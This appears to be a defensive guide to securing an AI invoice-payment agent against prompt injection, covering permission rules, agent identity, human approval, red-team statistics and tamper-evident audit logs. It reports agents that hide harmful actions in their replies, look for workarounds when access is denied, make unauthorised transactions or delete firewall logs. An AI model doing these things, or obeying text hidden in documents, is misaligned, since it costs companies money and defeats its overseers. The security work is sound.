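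Meta illustrates the rule with an email assistant. A spam message contains instructions to collect private messages and forward them to the attacker. The attack works only if the spam reaches the model, the model can access the inbox, and the assistant can send mail, so removing any one of these stops it. Meta bases the rule partly on one from the Chromium browser project and partly on Willison's "lethal trifecta".

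The invoice agent has all three properties. It reads strangers' PDFs, looks up orders and bank details, and sends money. Under Meta's rule, an agent that needs all three in one session must be supervised, through human approval or "another reliable means of validation". The original design broke this rule for every payment under €5,000. The narrower payment interface arguably satisfies it for payments, since fixed software now checks each one against records the supplier did not write. Requests to the currency tool also leave the company, so they need their own check.

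Limiting this agent to two properties causes problems whichever one it gives up. If it read only invoices from trusted senders, new suppliers would have to wait for a clerk, and an attacker who broke into a trusted supplier's systems could still send it hostile text. If it had no access to orders or bank details, it could not match invoices. If a person released every payment, the company would again be paying for that person's time. Meta concedes that some sought-after uses will not fit the rule easily, such as background processes where human approval is disruptive or ineffective.

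Splitting the work into separate sessions is less burdensome. One session reads the PDF and can only fill in an order number, an amount and a currency. The harness checks the format of each field and passes the three values to a fresh session, which looks up the order and requests the payment. The second session never receives the supplier's text. If the developers later add a free-text field for "remarks", that field would let the supplier's text reach the second session.

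Memory can also undo the split. mbgsec's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), a commentary on Meta's post, raises the question of whether changing the agent's stored state counts as property C, which matters for agents that keep lasting notes. It should count for the invoice agent, because a note can carry a supplier's text into later sessions. The commentary also points out that a single source can contain both untrusted and sensitive data, such as an inbox that holds spam and private mail.

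Two properties can be enough to cause harm. For example, an agent that has no private data but reads web pages and fills in forms could still submit something damaging on a stranger's instructions. Meta warns that the rule does not protect against excessive privileges or the agent's own mistakes. The rule would not stop an agent from splitting a genuine bill when the approver is away.

### Giving the agent its own identity

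The payment interface can apply the right limits only if it can identify the agent making a request and whom the agent is acting for. NIST's August 2026 post *Back to the Future* says that people commonly share their own passwords and keys with agents, so nobody can tell who carried out a transaction. It recommends giving each agent its own identifier, credentials and permissions, tied to the person or system that operates it. Existing standards can do much of this. SPIFFE issues identities to software, and OAuth 2.0 lets a program act for someone using a limited token instead of that person's password.

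In Help Net Security's *The first ten lines of a command policy for AI coding agents* (2026), Vinay Thakker, chief technology officer of KloudStax, distinguishes agents that do a job for the business from agents that do a task for an individual. Every agent should have its own identity. When an agent works for an individual, each request should also carry that person's identity, so that the agent can do only what both it and the person are allowed to do, and the logs show both names.

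The invoice agent mostly works for the business, so it normally acts under its own name alone. An employee who wants a payment brought forward should log in to an internal form instead of sending an email that anyone could imitate. The harness then attaches her identity to the request. If she has no right to change payment dates, the agent cannot change one for her, and she cannot later deny having asked. This arrangement would also have stopped the patching agent that deleted firewall logs for an insider with no special rights. It does not protect against a hostile PDF, because the supplier has no identity in the company's systems and the agent handles the invoice with its own full permissions. The company relies on the payment rules for that threat.

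Credentials should also expire quickly. NIST warns that anyone who obtains a static key or an ordinary access token can use it, and that people often leave these credentials in configuration files and logs. Thakker treats how long a credential lasts and whether the agent ever holds it as separate questions. He prefers a proxy, a program between the agent and the outside service, which checks the agent's identity, obtains a short-lived credential for one call and attaches it to the outgoing request. The invoice agent's harness could obtain a token that permits one payment, against one order, within five minutes. Rich Authorization Requests, an extension to OAuth, supports permissions this specific, and the DPoP standard ties a token to its rightful holder so that a stolen copy is useless.

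Thakker points out that a proxy becomes a confused deputy if it supplies a credential for any request the agent makes. If several agents share one credential behind the proxy, nobody can tell from the logs which agent made a request. He also warns that an agent holding a refresh token, which can be exchanged for new access tokens, in effect has a permanent key, even if each access token lasts only five minutes.

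The payment interface should check permissions at every request, not only when the agent starts. *What the NSA Agentic AI Advisory Actually Requires*, an article from the access-control vendor Permit.io, describes attackers who exploit outdated permissions in systems that check them only at startup. Checking every request makes payments depend on the checking service, so the company must decide what happens when that service is down. The interface can refuse all requests, which delays payments to suppliers, or allow them all, which removes the control. Refusing is better for payments because a late payment is usually easier to correct than a false one.

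Finally, somebody must be able to withdraw the agent's access. Biometric Update's *Kantara finds human identity risk models fall short for AI agents* reports on a risk framework from the Kantara Initiative, an identity industry group. The risks it lists include identities that still exist after the agent is gone, unused credentials that still work, and "identity drift", in which an agent gains abilities while its permissions stay the same. For the invoice agent, the duty manager who can revoke the payment credential should also be able to revoke any sub-agents' access and any tokens already issued. Five-minute tokens make this easier, because any that are missed soon expire.

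### NIST's ten tenets

NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) is studying how organisations can put these steps into practice. The project began on 5 February 2026 with the concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and Artificial Intelligence Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026). It covers agents that use tools to take actions. It excludes language models that work alone and systems that only retrieve documents for a model, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Seeks Input on AI Agent Identity Standards*. More than 600 responses to the paper helped shape the ten design tenets that NIST published on 27 October 2026 in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth and colleagues, 2026).

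Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* condenses the tenets into broader requirements, shown here with what each would mean for the invoice agent.

| Requirement | For the invoice agent |
|---|---|
| Each agent has an accountable identity, distinct from the people and systems it works for | Its own credentials, never a clerk's login |
| Others can trace the agent to whoever launched it | Its identity names the head of accounts payable as owner |
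| Access is minimal, temporary and revocable | A token for one payment that expires after five minutes |
| People become involved when the stakes rise | A person approves larger payments |
| What the agent may do is separate from what it decides to try | The payment interface applies its rules whatever the model requests |
| A tamper-evident record, which the agent cannot alter, shows what it did | A log outside the agent's reach |

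Organisations apply the tenets according to the risk of the agent's transactions, the environment it runs in, and the data and tools it can use. NIST intends the tenets to work together. Stopping a confused deputy, for example, takes delegation, least privilege, separate policy and deterministic access decisions. Even with a perfect identity system, a hostile PDF could still cause the invoice agent to make payments if the agent's credential allowed any payee.

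NIST acknowledges that standards and technology do not yet fully meet every tenet. According to its August post, work on credentials that link a consumer's agent to the consumer is at an early stage, and other specifications that would pass authority along a chain of agents, reducing it at each step, are still in development. A threat modelling group at the OpenID Foundation (2026), which develops identity standards, also sees a mismatch between the detailed answers agents expect from access systems and what organisations have built. A company can therefore adopt the tenets as design goals now, but it has reason to be wary of a vendor that claims to comply with all ten. The NCCoE plans demonstrations with commercial products, followed by a practice guide with example designs.

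### Human approval and its limits

Human approval is a popular safeguard against agent risk, and Meta's rule relies on it when an agent needs all three properties. NIST warns against relying on it too much, and compares the danger to attacks in which a criminal with a stolen password sends the victim repeated login prompts until the victim taps "approve" to make them stop. An agent that keeps asking for permission can also train people to click "allow", even when there is no attacker.

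In an invented example, the invoice agent handles 600 bills a month and a proper check takes four minutes, so checking all of them would take 40 hours. An approver with two hours a month for this would have 12 seconds for each bill. If only 30 bills needed her decision, she would have four minutes for each. The payment interface should therefore handle routine bills by fixed rules and send her only the large or unusual ones.

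She also has to base her approval on facts the agent did not supply. The screen should show the order, the delivery record and the approved bank account straight from the company's systems, with the invoice beside them. If it shows only the agent's summary, she is just checking whether the agent has described its own request convincingly. She should not be the person who placed the order, and refusing a payment should take no more effort than releasing it. If she refuses no payments in a year, every request may have been sound, or she may have stopped reading them. The company can test whether she is still reading them by putting a fake invoice in her queue.

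Some agents ask people for information as well as permission. NIST points out that an agent can use such a request to obtain a password and could then impersonate the user. The Model Context Protocol warns against requesting sensitive information this way. Staff should follow a simpler rule and never type a password or key into a message from an agent.

NIST also mentions approved "flight plans", in which a person agrees to a set of actions in advance rather than one at a time. This suits a task with a clear beginning and end, but it suits the invoice agent less well because a person approving a day's payments as one list can easily miss a false one.

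### The risk register

A risk register records each threat's score, its controls and the decision about the residual risk. Whoever accepts that risk should have authority over the money at stake. The invoice agent's developer is a poor choice, because he wants the agent to go live and any loss would come out of someone else's budget. Surace, a commentator quoted by Enterprise Security Tech, says every agent needs a human owner and someone must sign off on "what risks it is allowed to take". Each entry should state the residual risk in terms that whoever accepts it can judge, such as euros a day. Acceptance should expire, since a new tool or model version can change the risk.

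This row covers the threat that ranked first under the original permission.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Risk | Text in a supplier's document leads the agent to pay money the company does not owe |
| Risk owner | The head of accounts payable, by name |
| Score before controls | 5 × 5 = 25, critical |
| Controls in force | The four payment rules; a read-only database credential; a separate identity for the agent; payment tokens that expire after five minutes |
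| Evidence | The interface's settings; test requests that it refused; the list of people who can edit supplier accounts |
| Score after controls | 5 × 1 = 5, low |
| Residual risk | A supplier's text can still bring forward a payment that the company owes. If somebody has also falsified the supplier list, up to €20,000 a day could go to the wrong account without review; a separate entry covers changes to that list |
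| Accepted by | The chief financial officer, by name, with the date |
| Acceptance ends | After six months, or on any change to the model, the tools or the payment rules |

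## Testing the controls and stating how often they fail

The risk register depends on two kinds of claim about the invoice agent. The first is that the payment interface rejects certain requests, which a few test requests can confirm. The second is that the model seldom follows instructions hidden in a supplier's document. For the second claim, the auditor needs to know how often the model does follow them, and enough about the test to judge how reliable that figure is.

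### Repeated attempts

The threat ranking used the formula 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ for the chance that at least one of k independent attempts succeeds, where p is each attempt's chance of success. The formula holds because all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ.

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success (p) and the attacker makes 100 attempts (k), the chance that every attempt fails is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, so the attacker has a 63% chance of at least one success.

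In one published test, repeated attacks succeeded less often than they would have if each attempt were independent. The security company Gray Swan does red-teaming, in which people or programs attack a system with its owner's permission. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that attackers in one Gray Swan test succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. The formula, which assumes independence, would give 38% for ten attempts and 99% for 100.

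The formula overestimates the attacker's chance of success when some situations are much easier to attack than others. Suppose attacks succeed 2% of the time in half of the situations and never in the other half, so the average success rate is 1%. After 100 attempts in each situation, the chance of at least one success is 87% in each situation in the first half and zero in the rest. The average is 43%, but the formula gives 63%.

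Anthropic published an extreme case in July 2026 in the system card (the developer's report on its tests of a model) for Claude Opus 5. An automated attacker made 200 attempts in each of 14 scenarios where the model operated a computer through its screen. The attacker succeeded in 15 of the 2,800 attempts, or 0.54%, all in the same scenario. If the rate had been 0.54% in every scenario, the formula would predict at least one success in about nine of them. The average doesn't describe any of the scenarios, because the rate was 7.5% in one and zero in the other 13.

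Attempts are also not independent when an attacker learns from each refusal. The attacker is then more likely to succeed on the fiftieth attempt than on the first, so the formula gives too low a figure. Testers should therefore count successes by scenario as well as by attempt, and record results after one, ten and 100 attempts instead of calculating the later results from the first.

### What a clean test rules out

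If a control passes all n independent trials in a test, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. This limit is the failure rate p at which a test with no failures would happen only 5% of the time. The chance of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n.

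If the invoice agent's testers send it 300 doctored invoices and it obeys none of them, they can rule out failure rates above roughly 1% with 95% confidence. But at a 1% failure rate, an attacker who sends 100 emails would still have a 63% chance of at least one success. Reducing that chance to below 10% would require a failure rate of about 0.1%, and showing that would take about 2,850 trials without a failure. Few accounts departments will pay for that many trials, which is another reason to rely on the payment rules.

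One failure in n trials raises the upper limit on the failure rate from 3/n to about 4.7/n, and two raise it to 6.3/n. A team that finds one failure in 300 trials can therefore rule out only rates above 1.6%, and it can't claim a 1% limit by dismissing the failure as a fluke.

It is easy to read too much into a test in which no attacks succeed. In Anthropic's browser test, professional red-teamers attacked the model in 129 scenarios, with ten attempts in each, and none succeeded when Anthropic's strongest safeguards were on. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* treated this result as a possible solution. With 129 scenarios, the upper bound on the attack success rate is 2.3%. Using all 1,290 attempts would lower it to 0.23%, but only if attempts in the same scenario were independent, and the test with 14 scenarios suggests that they are not.

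Both figures also apply only to attacks like those tested. An attacker will prefer an attack that is not on the tester's list, rather than pick one from it at random.

### Fixed test sets and attackers who adapt

A fixed test set is a stored collection of attacks that testers run unchanged against each version of an agent, so any change in the score comes from the agent or from chance. The set takes few resources to run. An adaptive attacker revises the attack based on how the agent responds.

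In January 2025, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) measured how often attacks could hijack an AI agent. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes the work, which used AgentDojo, a public test in which a simulated agent does office tasks and comes across hostile text. The agent ran on the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which resisted the known attacks better than its predecessor. The strongest of those attacks succeeded 11% of the time.

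CAISI and red-teamers from the UK AI Security Institute then wrote new attacks for this model. They developed the attacks on a random part of the office tasks and measured them on the rest, so the result would not depend on details they had already seen. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in simulated travel, messaging and banking settings, which they were not designed for. The model is two years old, but a company that used only the fixed set would have reported an attack success rate of 11% rather than 81%.

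A fixed set of attacks can also be too weak for the model under test. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) took attacks that had worked on one model and tried them on others. Attacks that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on the other models. None of the attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL, a much weaker model, worked on Opus 4.5. A vendor could run a thousand attacks like these against a strong model, get a perfect score and learn almost nothing about how well it resists stronger attacks.

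Zorz (2026) also warns, in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, that a larger number of attacks may be the same attack repeated. Dziemian and colleagues removed exact copies from their data and still found 63 successful attacks that differed by only a few words. If the invoice agent's 300 doctored PDFs are rewordings of one idea, the 3/n bound does not apply with n = 300.

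Developers now automate adaptive attacks. OpenAI trained a model called GPT-Red to attack its other models while those models learned to resist. According to Help Net Security's *GPT-Red beat human red teamers on a prompt injection test* (2026), GPT-Red succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios it had not trained on, while human red-teamers succeeded in a small share. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) says the company built the model partly because its latest models had already saturated the commonly used tests.

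The invoice agent's team needs both kinds of test. The team can run a fixed set every week to catch changes. People or programs that adapt their attacks should test the agent before it goes live and after any major change.

### Red-team results from 2026

Dziemian and colleagues report the largest set of public results, from a competition that Gray Swan ran. The UK AI Security Institute helped design the scenarios and sponsored the competition together with several developers. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, which they saw only under random names, and succeeded at least once against every model. The success rate ranged from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and successes kept rising roughly in line with attempts.

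The participants knew more than a real attacker would. They could read the conversation up to the point of attack and knew exactly which action they had to cause. But they had only one turn, so they could not build up an attack over several exchanges. The researchers treat the rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks and warn against reading them as a measure of a deployed product's security.

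The figures are also lower because, in most scenarios, an attempt counted as a success only if the agent took the harmful action and then hid it in its final reply. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts but hid it in only about half of those. The 16% figure matters more for the invoice agent, since a false payment costs the same whether or not the agent mentions it.

System cards give results for newer models. The Opus 5 figures are for the model with extended reasoning switched on. Opus 5's "probes" check each tool's output before the model acts on it.

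| Test | Attacks and attempts | Safeguards or settings | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public competition, 13 models | People revising their attacks; about 272,000 attempts in all | Reasoning off for most models | 0.5% to 8.5% of attempts |
| Claude Opus 5, Gray Swan set | 1,130 fixed attacks; 15 attempts | None added | 2.0% chance of at least one success |
| Claude Opus 5, coding | Automated attacker; 40 scenarios, 200 attempts each | None added | 0.56% of attempts; 13 scenarios |
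| Same | Same | Probes | 0.18% of attempts; 4 scenarios |
| Claude Opus 5, computer use | Automated attacker; 14 scenarios, 200 attempts each | None added | 0.54% of attempts; 1 scenario |
| Same | Same | Probes | 0.25% of attempts; 1 scenario |
| Claude Opus 5, browser | Red-teamers' attacks; 129 scenarios, 10 attempts each | None added | 3.70% of attempts; 11 scenarios |
| Same | Same | Probes and a filter that blocks dangerous actions | No successes |
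| GPT-6 Astra, Gray Swan set | 1,810 fixed attacks; 15 attempts | On | 8.5% chance of at least one success |

In the coding test, the attacker succeeded in only 0.56% of attempts but got through in a third of the scenarios, so a report needs both counts. Gray Swan had trained the attacker against earlier models before Anthropic used it on Opus 5, so it was not fully adapted to the new model.

A buyer can compare models within one company's system card, but can't safely compare the 2.0% for Opus 5 with the 8.5% for Astra, because those figures come from different cards. GPT-5.6 Sol, an older OpenAI model, appears in both, and its figure after 15 attempts is 20.0% in Anthropic's card and 27.0% in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). OpenAI's attacks came from two rounds of the competition and Anthropic's from one, and the companies may have tested the model under different settings.

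OpenAI also reports that Astra resisted 99.79% of indirect attacks from GPT-Red. The company trained Astra against GPT-Red, so this mainly shows that the training worked against that attacker. The Gray Swan result is worse but more useful to a customer, because outsiders wrote the attacks.

### From a model to an agent

None of these results is a failure rate for the invoice agent, even if it runs on one of the models in the table, because the same model can behave very differently in another setting. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6 withstood all 200 attempts in a coding environment without added safeguards. When it operated a computer through the screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and attackers had broken through in 78.6% of cases by the 200th attempt. With safeguards, the rate by the 200th attempt was still 57.1%.

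A model's settings also affect how often attacks succeed. SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks* reports that attacks spread over several messages succeeded 88.3% of the time against Grok 4.1 Fast, but 43.5% with its reasoning mode on. A report that named the model but omitted the setting could be wrong by a factor of two. Cisco sells security products, and it tested the models without the software around them, so neither figure measures how often an agent would fail.

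Some of the protection is part of the developer's own products, as it was in OpenAI's tests after the July break-in. Anthropic's zero result in the browser test came from the model with its probes and filter, running inside Anthropic's software. The invoice agent may not have the probes or the filter, but its payment interface could still make it safer than any figure for its model indicates.

OpenAI tested GPT-Red on a complete agent, an AI-run vending machine in its office. After practising in a simulation, GPT-Red attacked the live machine and achieved all three of its goals, including cancelling another customer's order. Competitions are also moving towards testing complete agents. *Beam Model Technical Report*, which the developer Reflection published in November 2026, describes a Gray Swan contest with prizes for attacking agents in the form companies deploy, including the harness.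 The report calls the contest the largest and most realistic of its kind so far, though Reflection is one of the sponsors.

The invoice agent's team should therefore test the whole route from the email to the payment order, on a copy of the system that can't reach the bank. It should count how often the model makes a false request, which shows how often the payment interface has to block one. It should also count how often such a request gets past the interface, because that is the risk the chief financial officer accepts.

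Testers can use the same copy to measure how often the agent takes shortcuts without an attacker. They remove the approver, let a credential expire or take the currency tool offline, and count how often the agent looks for a workaround. OpenAI ran a comparable test in which models met barriers such as denied access. GPT-5.6 Sol tried another route in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%, both at their highest reasoning setting. Most of the situations were low-stakes, and OpenAI had switched off the outer safeguards.

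In another OpenAI test, with deliberately confusing office tasks, Sol made unauthorised transactions 38.0% of the time. Adding instructions on when to ask the user first cut that rate to 7.4%, and cut Astra's from 6.8% to 4.3%. Because instructions affect the failure rate, a team that edits them after testing is no longer running the agent it tested. Even 4.3% is far too high for an agent with an unlimited payment credential.

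### When a test result expires

Switching to a new model or version can raise or lower the failure rate. In Anthropic's browser test without safeguards, attacks succeeded 31.5% of the time on Opus 4.8 and 3.70% on Opus 5. But switching from Sonnet 5 to Mythos 5, another model from the same developer, would have raised the rate from 0.93% to 29.7%. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* notes that more capable models were not always more resistant to attack.

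The team also has to repeat the tests of the model when somebody changes the instructions, the harness, the safeguards or a tool, including a tool's description, because each affects what the model reads or can do. Tests of the payment interface need repeating less often, only when somebody changes the interface or the records it relies on.

Running a fixed set of attacks every week helps detect changes a vendor makes without notice, but a small set can miss small changes. If the failure rate rises from zero to 5%, the repeated-attempt formula gives a set of 50 attacks a 92% chance of showing at least one failure that week, but only a 39% chance if the rate rises to 1%.

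Test evidence also goes out of date when the agent hasn't changed, because attackers find new methods. Gray Swan held its competition six times between late 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic has retired an older test on which its models had stopped making mistakes, and OpenAI has dropped two tests. A test result should therefore have an expiry date. AIUC-1, a certification standard for AI agents, calls for periodic retests.

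### What a test report contains

Suppose outside testers spend two weeks attacking the invoice agent, and the company sends its auditor this summary of the invented test:

> We ran 600 prompt injection attacks against the invoice agent. It blocked 99% of them. The control is effective.

Every number in it is correct, but the auditor can't tell which agent the testers attacked, what they knew, what counts as blocked or what happened in the other 1%. A sound report of the same test would look like this.

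| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Version | Full model version, as returned with each reply; version numbers of the harness, instructions and tool descriptions; dates of the test |
| Configuration | Production settings with reasoning on; a copy of the payment interface with all four payment rules on; no connection to the bank |
| Attacker's knowledge | The testers knew the tools and the payment rules and saw the result of each attempt. They could not read the instructions and could act only by sending emails with PDFs |
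| Attempts | 20 scenarios with 30 attempts each. The testers revised their attacks as they went and used 34 clearly different approaches |
| Success criterion | The agent makes a payment request that it does not make for the same invoice without the hidden text, according to the payment interface's log |
| Failures | Six requests: five in the scenario with credit notes and one in the scenario with invoices in two currencies. The interface refused five. The sixth brought forward a payment that the company owed |
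| Genuine invoices | The agent handled 196 of 200 correctly under the same settings |
| Change made | The session that reads the PDF now passes on only an order number, an amount and a currency |
| Retest | The six original attacks, 20 times each, and 150 new attempts in each of the two scenarios. No successes, which leaves an upper limit of about 2% for each scenario |
| Not tested | Attacks through the currency tool or through notes already in memory |
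| Expires | After three months, or on any change to the items under version and configuration |

The failures line adds the most to the summary, whose 1% failure rate is an average over 20 scenarios. In the credit note scenario, attackers succeeded in five of 30 attempts. At that rate, an attacker who sent ten emails would have an 84% chance of at least one false request. The 18 scenarios without a failure also call for some caution, because 30 clean attempts in each rule out only failure rates above about 10%.

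The line on genuine invoices is there because an agent could resist every attack by refusing every invoice. The accounts department would soon switch off any control that made it do this. The team should rerun the same 200 invoices after the change, in case the narrower session now rejects some that used to go through.

The retest repeats each attack more than once because a single failure is weak evidence that the change worked. Dziemian and colleagues found that many successful attacks did not work a second time, even on the same model. An attack that works half the time has a 1 in 32 chance of failing five times in a row, even if the agent has not changed. The retest also includes new attempts because a change may stop the six known attacks but not slightly reworded versions of them.

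The attack texts belong in a restricted file, separate from the report, because a customer or supplier who received them could use them. The auditor can pick a few from that file, watch the testers run them again and compare the results with the payment interface's log.

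## Keeping a record of what the agent did

A test covers a few weeks on a copy of the system. To show what the invoice agent did during the rest of the year, the company needs an audit trail, a record from which an outsider can reconstruct who or what did something, when, on whose authority and with what result. Ordinary software logs seldom contain all of this. From a line such as "payment scheduled, €6,240, success", a technician can see that the payment interface is running, but an auditor can't see who wanted the payment or whose text the agent had read.

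### The record of one payment

Suppose a supplier emails an invoice for €6,240, due at the end of November. An employee in purchasing logs in to the internal form and asks for payment on the 12th. The agent requests the payment, the payment interface holds it because it is above €5,000, and the approver releases it. The full record might look like this.

| Field | Entry | Question that fails without it |
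|---|---|---|
| Agent identity | Invoice agent, under its own payment credential | Which agent or person made the request? |
| User represented | Employee 2207, logged in to the internal form | Who wanted the money to go out early, and did she have the right to ask? |
| Model and configuration | Full model version; harness 3.8; instructions 41; tool descriptions 17; reasoning on | Which other payments came from the same set-up? |
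| Input source | Email 90233 and its PDF; purchase order 5518; form entry 612; no notes from memory | Whose words led to the request? |
| Tool call and arguments | Payment interface, schedule payment: order 5518, €6,240, account ending 0471, 12 November | What exactly did the agent ask for? |
| Permission decision | Held for approval under version 6 of the payment rules; order, delivery and account checks passed | Did the payment rules work? |
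| Approval | Employee 1140 released the payment | Did a person approve it, and who? |
| Result | The bank accepted the order and returned a reference number | Did the payment go through? |
| Time | 10 November, UTC: request and hold 09:14:31; release 10:42:07; bank's reply 10:42:09 | Did the approval come before the payment? |

The configuration field matters most when somebody discovers a fault late. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* asks buyers of security tests whether the tester could identify the affected runs if it found out three months later that its harness had been misconfigured. The invoice agent's owner could face the same problem. If the company records the harness version and version 3.8 turns out to misread credit notes, it can list every payment that went through that version. Without the version number, it would have to recheck every payment since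 the earliest date the fault could have appeared.

The log should also include refusals. If it contains only successful payments, an auditor who sees a year without a bad payment can't tell whether the interface refused forty requests or never received one that broke a rule.

In most runs no employee asks for anything. The harness should then write "none" in the field for the user represented, because a blank could also mean that it failed to record a name. The interface should copy the account number as it was at the time of the request, not just point to the approved supplier list, because somebody may edit the list afterwards.

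No single system holds all nine fields. The mail server has the email, the harness has the configuration, the payment interface has the decision and the approval, and the bank has the result. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a NIST report (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), lists logging across distributed infrastructure among the field's unsolved problems. For the invoice agent, a modest remedy is to give each run a number and send it with every request, so that the number appears in both the payment interface's log and the bank's reference field. The systems' clocks also have to agree, because if the bank's clock were ten seconds slow, the payment above would appear to come before its approval.

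### Hash chaining

The payment produces three log records: the request, the release and the bank's reply. An administrator with access to the log could later change the amount or delete the release. Hash chaining makes many such changes visible. A hash function turns text of any length into a fixed-length fingerprint. SHA-256, a common choice, produces a fingerprint of 64 characters. The same text always gives the same fingerprint, changing one digit gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to find two different texts with the same fingerprint.

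Writing H for the hash function, the logging software works as follows:

1. It writes record 1, which has no predecessor, and computes h₁ = H(record 1).
2. It writes record 2 with h₁ inside it and computes h₂ = H(record 2). Because record 2 contains h₁, h₂ depends on both records.
3. It writes record 3 with h₂ inside it and computes h₃ = H(record 3).

With invented fingerprints, shortened to four characters, the chain looks like this.

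| Record | Content | Previous fingerprint | Own fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent requests €6,240; the interface holds the payment | None | 7c1e |
| 2 | Employee 1140 releases the payment | 7c1e | b09a |
| 3 | The bank accepts the payment | b09a | 4f52 |

An auditor checks the chain by recomputing each record's fingerprint and comparing it with the one stored in the next record. If somebody has changed €6,240 to €4,240 in record 1, that record's fingerprint might now be 19d3, but record 2 still contains 7c1e. If somebody has deleted record 2, record 3 still contains b09a, which doesn't match the fingerprint of any remaining record.

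The last record has no such protection. Nothing after record 3 contains 4f52, so anyone who can edit the log can change or delete that record without causing a mismatch. Someone who controls the whole log can also change record 1, recompute all the later fingerprints in a fraction of a second, and give the auditor a false chain that passes every check.

The company can limit this by keeping the latest fingerprint somewhere its administrators can't reach. Each evening it could send that fingerprint to the auditor, or to a time-stamping service that signs it with the date. An administrator could then rewrite only the records made since the previous evening. Digital signatures on the records help only if someone other than the administrator holds the signing key, because whoever holds it can also sign a false chain.

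Chaining also can't reveal records that nobody wrote. If an administrator switches off logging for an afternoon, the records from before and after still form an unbroken chain. The auditor can find the gap by comparing the number of logged payments with the bank's records. If the bank lists 412 payments and the log has 409, three are missing from the log.

The payment interface can prevent such gaps by refusing to act until the log confirms that it has stored the request. Payments then stop when the log fails. The finance team will dislike this, but it is broadly consistent with the US agencies' October 2026 practices. According to The Vanguard USA, those practices call for shutdown policies that cover monitoring outages, and for operators to confirm that logging works before restarting an agent.

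### The receiving system's log and the agent's account

A chain preserves false entries as well as true ones, so an auditor also needs to know who wrote each record. The payment interface writes its log from the requests it receives and sends the bank the same amount it records, so the agent can't leave a payment out of that log or misstate the amount. The agent could do either in its own account, which comes from the same model as the payment request.

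The best source depends on the fact in dispute. The bank has the strongest record of whether money moved, because nobody at the company can edit it. The interface's log is a better source for the permission decision. Only the harness has the text that the model received, and an instruction hidden in a PDF can't change what the harness logs. The harness should copy that text to a store where it can add entries but not change them.

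The service that issues the agent's payment tokens also keeps a useful log. TechRadar's contributor complains that the October practices list the model, the harness, the host and the network as layers to monitor but omit identity, the layer "through which a deployed agent actually acts". The omission matters for the invoice agent because a payment token that matches none of its runs may mean that somebody else is using its identity.

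A receiving system can record only the information it receives, so if the agent used a clerk's login, the log would attribute the agent's actions to the clerk. The log can also contain text that a supplier wrote. For example, a supplier could enter "approved by finance director" as an invoice number, and a hurried reader, or a language model summarising the log, might take it for an approval. The interface should therefore reject invoice numbers that don't fit a narrow format.

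CISA, the US cyber security agency, published a guide to logging in August 2026. According to Help Net Security's *CISA’s logging guidance works beyond government* (2026), the guide treats the output of AI tools that analyse logs as derived data, not as an authoritative record of events. The same rule makes sense for the invoice agent's explanations of its own payments.

It also suits the reasoning that many models write out before they act. Suppose the invoice agent writes, "The order matches and the goods have arrived, so I will schedule the payment." An auditor can check both facts in the company's records, but she can't conclude that they caused the request, because the model could have written the same sentence if a hidden line in the PDF had prompted the payment. Storing the reasoning with a fingerprint shows that the model produced those words at that time, but not that they are the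 true explanation.

Investigators can test a suspected cause by changing the input. Using a copy of the system, they run the agent 20 times on the original email and 20 times on the same email without the hidden line. If the agent makes the false request in 18 of the first 20 runs and in none of the others, the hidden line very probably caused it. The agent's stated reasoning is still worth keeping because it may suggest which line to remove.

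### Incidents that nobody can reproduce

These reruns work only if the company kept everything the model received. NIST's Internal Report 8621, published in November 2026, summarises a May workshop on AI incidents that had more than 400 participants. According to ExecutiveGov, they discussed how investigators may be unable to reproduce an incident because an AI system can produce different outputs under similar conditions.

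According to NIST's *Speakers, Presenters, Panelists* (2026), speaker Kyriakos Lambros of the security company Zenity argued that investigations fail without a "reproducibility envelope" captured before the incident. For the invoice agent, the envelope would contain the assembled text at each turn, the model's version and settings, the tool descriptions, the notes from memory and every tool reply. Even then, a single rerun proves little, so investigators have to compare how often each outcome occurs over many runs. They also need access to the old model, which the vendor may have withdrawn, so the contract should require notice before the vendor withdraws a version.

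Workshop participants also asked for "reasoning-layer telemetry", meaning records of activity inside an agent that network and log-in monitoring would miss. The phrase can cover both the sequence of texts, tool requests and replies, which the harness can record as events, and the model's written reasoning, which remains a claim even when it is recorded. A company buying such a product should ask which of these the product stores.

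Much of the evidence may belong to model providers, resellers and cloud companies, which can each hold part of the technical record. Participants wanted contracts to include audit rights and commitments on evidence. Legal 500's *When The Model Becomes The Crime Scene* (2026) warns that a compromised language model may leave no reliable forensic records and that a vendor's contract may not mention cooperation. The warning is fair for a poisoned model, whose outputs shift only slightly, but too pessimistic for the invoice agent, because its payments all pass through ordinary software that the company controls.

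NIST plans to examine how logging should change for AI, which could lead to an update of SP 800-92, its guide to log management. MeriTalk reports that the work could cover telemetry, the origin of data and forensic evidence, but that NIST has set no deadlines.

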